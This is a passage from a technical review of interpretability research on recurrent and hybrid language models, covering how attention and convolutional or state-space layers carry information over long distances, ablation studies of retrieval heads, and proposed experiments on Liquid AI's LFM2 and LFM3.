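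If neurons turn out to be the right unit of analysis, the original Mamba design may be harder to interpret because it has no feed-forward layers. Liquid AI's LFM2 has many of them and public weights, so researchers could test whether its neurons are equally easy to describe.

### Comparing the sizes studied

The gap between recurrent models and transformers depends on the method. The table shows the largest non-hybrid models in these studies and in the earlier work on Mamba's circuits.

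| Method | Largest recurrent model | Largest transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with an added vector | RWKV, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 7 billion |
| Patching to locate facts | Mamba, 2.8 billion | Pythia, 2.8 billion |
| SAEs on the running total | Mamba, 130 million | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
| Finding circuits for a task | Mamba, 370 million | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size not public |

The first two rows are equal because the researchers chose to compare models of similar size. For SAEs, the transformer is about 70 times as large. The methods for finding circuits also differ, since Lindsey and colleagues traced features through a large model with tools that the Mamba researchers didn't use.

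Hybrids let researchers study recurrent layers in larger models, but the strongest tests have been run only on smaller ones. In the largest model Young studied, Qwen3.5-27B, he measured only how closely features resembled the model's own writes. The average resemblance among the best-matched features fell from 0.26 in the 0.8-billion-parameter model to 0.15 at four billion and 0.09 at 27 billion, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The method seems to get worse as models grow, at least with its current training. It isn't clear whether the cause is the recurrent state or the SAE, because SAEs trained on transformers can also reconstruct accurately without learning useful features.

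## How hybrid models carry information over long distances

A hybrid model combines attention with recurrent or convolutional layers, so information from early in a text may reach the end by more than one route. In Liquid AI's hybrids, a person can rule out most of these routes by reading the list of layers.

### Adding up the reach

Each convolution layer in LFM2-1.2B mixes a token with the two before it, so it can move information forward by at most two tokens. The feed-forward networks can't move information between tokens. The model's ten convolution layers together can therefore carry information at most 20 tokens. Information from further back must pass through at least one of the six attention layers.

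In LFM3-1.7B, the kernels cover seven tokens, so each convolution layer reaches back six. Each sliding-window layer covers 256 tokens, so it reaches back 255, assuming the window includes the current token.

| Model | Reach of convolutions | Reach of sliding windows | Total reach | Global attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B | 10 × 2 = 20 | none | 20 tokens | 6 |
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 18 × 2 = 36 | none | 36 tokens | 6 |
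| LFM2-2.6B | 22 × 2 = 44 | none | 44 tokens | 8 |
| LFM3-1.7B | 13 × 6 = 78 | 5 × 255 = 1,275 | 1,353 tokens | 6 |

These limits are calculated from the layouts Liquid AI has published. They are short compared with the texts the models accept, which can be up to about 32,000 tokens for LFM2 and 256,000 for LFM3. The practical reach is probably even shorter, because the gates and kernel weights can shrink a signal long before it travels the full distance.

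Suppose a contract names the buyer, and a question 5,000 tokens later asks who the buyer is. In LFM2-1.2B, at least one attention layer must have moved the name. If the name moved in a single jump, that jump started at most 20 tokens after it, because the convolutions couldn't have carried it any further. But several attention layers might instead have relayed the name through tokens in between. The arithmetic identifies the possible routes, but it doesn't show which heads were involved, how the name was represented, or how the feed-forward networks changed it on the way.

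(The limit applies to a single pass through the model. A model that repeats the name in its own answer brings it back within reach of the convolutions.)

A 16-layer transformer with global attention in every layer can move information directly between distant tokens in any of its 16 layers, while LFM2-1.2B can do so in only six. Researchers therefore have fewer layers to search, but the attention in each of those six can be as complicated as in a transformer layer.

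### Switching attention off

Researchers can learn much less from the layout of a hybrid with state-space layers, because the hidden state can carry information any distance if the decays don't erase it. They have to run experiments to find out which route the model uses.

*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) tested two sizes of Google's RecurrentGemma and a 51-billion-parameter version of AI21's Jamba. The models had to find a piece of information hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of irrelevant text. The researchers let the models read the text normally, then switched off every attention head while the models answered. All three scored zero, and repeating the text and the question didn't help. An earlier study of the smaller RecurrentGemma, *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval*, also found that the model failed completely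 without attention, although keeping two of the ten heads in each layer was nearly enough for full performance.

Michalak and Abreu report that about 15% of heads are enough for near-perfect retrieval. (Their account of Jamba is inconsistent. One passage describes near-perfect retrieval with five of 32 heads per layer, while another describes a collapse at six.)

They also changed which tokens the smaller RecurrentGemma could attend to while answering. Hiding the target text lowered the model's score from 50.3% to 3.7%, and hiding everything else raised it to 85.7%. When the model could attend only to the target text but gave every token in it equal weight, the score was again 3.7%. So the model needed both access to the target text and the right pattern of weights within it.

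The researchers' conclusion that only attention performs retrieval in these models fits the results well, but their claim that the recurrent layers contribute nothing goes too far. As they acknowledge, zeroing a head's output changes the input to every later layer, so the recurrent layers may have failed partly because they received input unlike anything in training.

### Heads that gather and heads that aggregate

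Removing all of Jamba's attention lowered its score by about 42 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, but by only 6.6 points on GLUE, which tests basic language understanding. The format of MMLU may explain much of this gap. The model has to answer with the letter of the right option, so it must look up the letter as well as know the answer.

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) traced this look-up to two kinds of head. A gather head collects the contents of each option at its last token, usually a line break. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt finds the line break for the right option and retrieves the letter. In a cut-down version of the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, disabling either of two such heads lowered the MMLU score from 66% to about 25%, no better than guessing. The model's score on tests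 that mainly need knowledge stayed at 39%.

The researchers found the same two steps in models made entirely of state-space layers. In the hybrid Zamba2-7B, which has about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer, attention layers carry out the second step instead. Stopping nine attention heads from bringing information to the final token, while leaving every state-space layer intact, lowered the MMLU score from 64.3% to 34.9%, but the knowledge score stayed at about 70%.

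A broader test ranked heads by how much disabling each one harmed the model's ability to look up entries in a made-up dictionary. The table shows scores before and after disabling the top 30.

| Model | MMLU | School maths (GSM8K) | Extracting facts from web pages (SWDE) | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, transformer | 68.1 → 38.7 | 27.3 → 7.8 | 90.8 → 74.0 | 68.5 → 64.4 |
| Zamba2-7B, hybrid | 65.1 → 54.0 | 60.5 → 18.4 | 91.7 → 43.7 | 70.6 → 67.3 |
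| Llamba-8B, Mamba-2 only | 60.7 → 58.1 | not tested | 20.0 → 18.1 | 69.1 → 68.2 |

Retrieval was easiest to localize in the two models with attention. Llamba's performance hardly changed, which suggests that its retrieval is spread over many weaker heads. However, it was so poor at extracting facts from web pages that its score on that test had little room to fall.

Removing part of a model can lower its score for many reasons, so it is stronger evidence if putting an attention head back restores the ability. Bick and colleagues trained Mamba-2 layers to imitate Llama's layers one at a time and assembled them into a model that scored 33% on MMLU. Putting back one of Llama's original attention heads raised the score to 44%, and putting back two raised it to 50%.

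In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) then used this finding to design hybrids. They kept the most important retrieval heads of Llama-3.2-1B, replaced the rest with recurrent ones and trained the result to imitate the original. The new model reached 49% of the original's average score on retrieval-heavy tests with no attention heads, and 95% with ten of the original 512. Adding the ten heads also raised its accuracy on the dictionary task from 13% to 99%, but left its knowledge scores about the same. A researcher studying how such a model looks things up can therefore start with those few heads.

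The placement of the attention layers also matters. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* (2026) compares hybrids with 340 million parameters that differ only in this placement. Placement determined whether a model could recall information from its context, but made little difference to standard language-modelling scores. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a hybrid can carry information over long distances.

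### What recurrent layers contribute

If attention handles lookup, the recurrent layers must do something else, because models perform far worse without them. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed each type of layer from Qwen3.5-0.8B. Its perplexity rose from 7.6 to 625 without the six attention layers and to about 268,000 without the 18 recurrent ones. In the smaller Falcon-H1-0.5B, whose layers run attention and Mamba-2 side by side, perplexity rose from 5.6 to 18 without attention and to 295 without Mamba-2.

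Both components matter, but these results don't establish what each one does. Removing 18 random layers from the Qwen model lowered its average benchmark score to 19.9%, almost the same as the 20.2% it scored without its recurrent layers. A single layer can also account for most of the effect. In a test of removing five random sets of six layers, the set that included the model's first layer raised perplexity to about 204,000. The other four sets averaged 350, which was lower than the perplexity after removing attention.

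*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine hybrids by deleting parts of their memory while keeping all their layers. Each model first read a context, such as a small dictionary or an instruction to answer in French. The researchers then deleted either attention's stored records or the recurrent layers' hidden states before giving the model a question. The table shows the results for two of the hybrids.

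| Task | Model | Both memories | Attention's records only | Hidden states only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a dictionary entry | Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| | Falcon-H1-34B | 100% | 85% | 0% |
| Answer in the requested language | Qwen3.5-4B | 97% | 1% | 70% |
| | Falcon-H1-34B | 96% | 25% | 41% |
| Keep to a persona, such as a pirate | Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 14% | 49% |
| | Falcon-H1-34B | 80% | 33% | 18% |

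No model could look up a dictionary entry from its hidden states alone. All nine models carried the language instruction mainly in their hidden states, but only seven carried the persona that way. The two exceptions were the larger Falcon models, so hybrids differ in how they carry the same kind of information.

Deleting a memory puts a model in an unusual state, so another experiment combined attention's records from one context with hidden states from another. Qwen3.5-4B then always gave the dictionary entry from the first context in the language requested in the second. Falcon-H1-34B did so in about 71% of cases.

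The hidden states seem to preserve the general topic of a text better than its exact words. After reading a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream", a model with only its hidden states tended to report that "sleep" had been on the list. Qwen3.5-4B made this mistake for 87% of such lists, compared with 10% for lists of unrelated words.

A software problem could easily produce false zeros in experiments like these. Afendulev and colleagues found that many public versions of hybrid models silently ignore a restored hidden state when they receive several tokens at once. The recurrent layers then seem to carry no information, whatever they had stored. Before recording any results, the team checked that restoring the state changed each model's output.

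### Retrieval after the last attention layer

Even without such errors, a zero on these tests doesn't prove that recurrent layers never retrieve facts. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) gave models stories in which, for example, a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. To say where the ball is, the model has to identify Alice as its owner, then look up where she is.

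In the hybrids where the team traced these steps, recurrent layers carried the key (Alice) forward, and attention layers did most of the lookup. Only four of the 52 layers in NVIDIA's Nemotron-H have attention, but those four accounted for 95% of the shift from key to answer on one version of the task. Copying the changes in eight heads of the last attention layer reproduced nearly all of the key's effect.

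The team then tested whether the recurrent layers after the last attention layer retrieve information. They replaced these layers' hidden states with states from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places, so that Alice was in the kitchen. If these layers looked up Alice in their own memory, "kitchen" should become more likely. In Nemotron-H, the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" rose by a factor of 2.7 on average, and they rose in all 200 stories. Three other hybrids showed smaller effects and three showed none.

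These layers usually didn't change the model's first choice, because attention had already given "garden" a large lead. When the researchers removed the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the swapped state increased the share of stories in which Nemotron-H's first choice was "kitchen" by 22 percentage points. The effect disappeared when the answers were numbers instead of places.

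This is consistent with the zeros Afendulev and colleagues reported. Their models had to do the whole look-up without attention's records, whereas Nemotron-H's last layers received a key that earlier layers had already worked out. The two teams also tested different models. But the result shows that some hybrids have a second retrieval route, and a model's layout isn't enough to tell whether it has one. NVIDIA made one of the models that showed the effect by shrinking another that didn't.

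In hybrids whose attention covers only a limited window, recurrent layers may have to carry more of the long-distance information. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that in small models trained to recall pairs, long runs of state-space layers gradually made the answer easier to read from the model's activity. The researchers hypothesize that these layers bring in pairs from outside the attention window.

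LFM2 can't have a second long-distance route of this kind, because each of its convolution layers reaches back only two tokens. A convolution layer after the last attention layer therefore can't retrieve a fact stored thousands of tokens earlier unless attention has already copied it to a nearby token.

### What researchers could test in Liquid AI's models

There appears to be no published interpretability study of LFM2. LFM3 and the largest LFM2.5 model came out only in October 2026, so outside researchers have had little time to examine them. Lechner describes tests that Liquid AI ran while designing LFM2, but these compare candidate designs and don't show what the convolutions in a trained LFM2 compute. The company's technical report attributes long-range retrieval to the attention blocks. The reach calculation confirms that long-range retrieval needs these blocks, but it doesn't show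 which heads perform it.

Researchers could find out with existing methods, because LFM2's weights are public and run in Hugging Face's standard library. LFM2-1.2B has 192 attention heads, 32 in each of its six attention layers. Researchers could run the dictionary task 192 times, disabling a different head each time. They could then use activation patching to identify which heads carry the right entry to the final token.

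Blocking attention to a single token would be less reliable, for the same reason as in Mamba. If three convolution layers come before an attention layer, they may have copied information about a name into the next six tokens. A researcher would have to block attention to all seven positions to be sure of hiding it.

MambaLRP's rule for gates would also need a small change for LFM2, because Mamba's gate multiplies two quantities that depend on the input, while LFM2's block multiplies three. If all three equal 2, the output is 8, but the gradient times the input is 12 × 2 = 24. Passing back a third of the relevance, instead of the half used for Mamba, would restore the correct total.

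Ordinary sparse autoencoders would work on LFM2's running total, but WriteSAE wouldn't apply, because LFM2 has no recurrent table to write to.

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) tested hybrid models, including some with sliding windows, by hiding one of eight possible answers in texts of about 16,000 tokens and training a simple classifier on each layer's activity at the final token. The answer reaches that token at the layer where the classifier starts to succeed. The same test would be useful for LFM3, where an answer from that far back should first appear at or after a global attention layer.

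Researchers could also use LFM3 to test how attention finds the answer. Liquid AI says that half of each global attention head's dimensions match tokens by content regardless of distance, while the other half also take position into account. Disabling one half at a time would show whether a head finds a fact mainly by its content or its position.

The language instruction would make another good test. In most of the hybrids that Afendulev and colleagues studied, it travelled mainly in the hidden states. But in LFM2-1.2B, an instruction more than 20 tokens back can influence the answer only through attention. Disabling heads one at a time would show whether the same heads carry instructions and look up facts.
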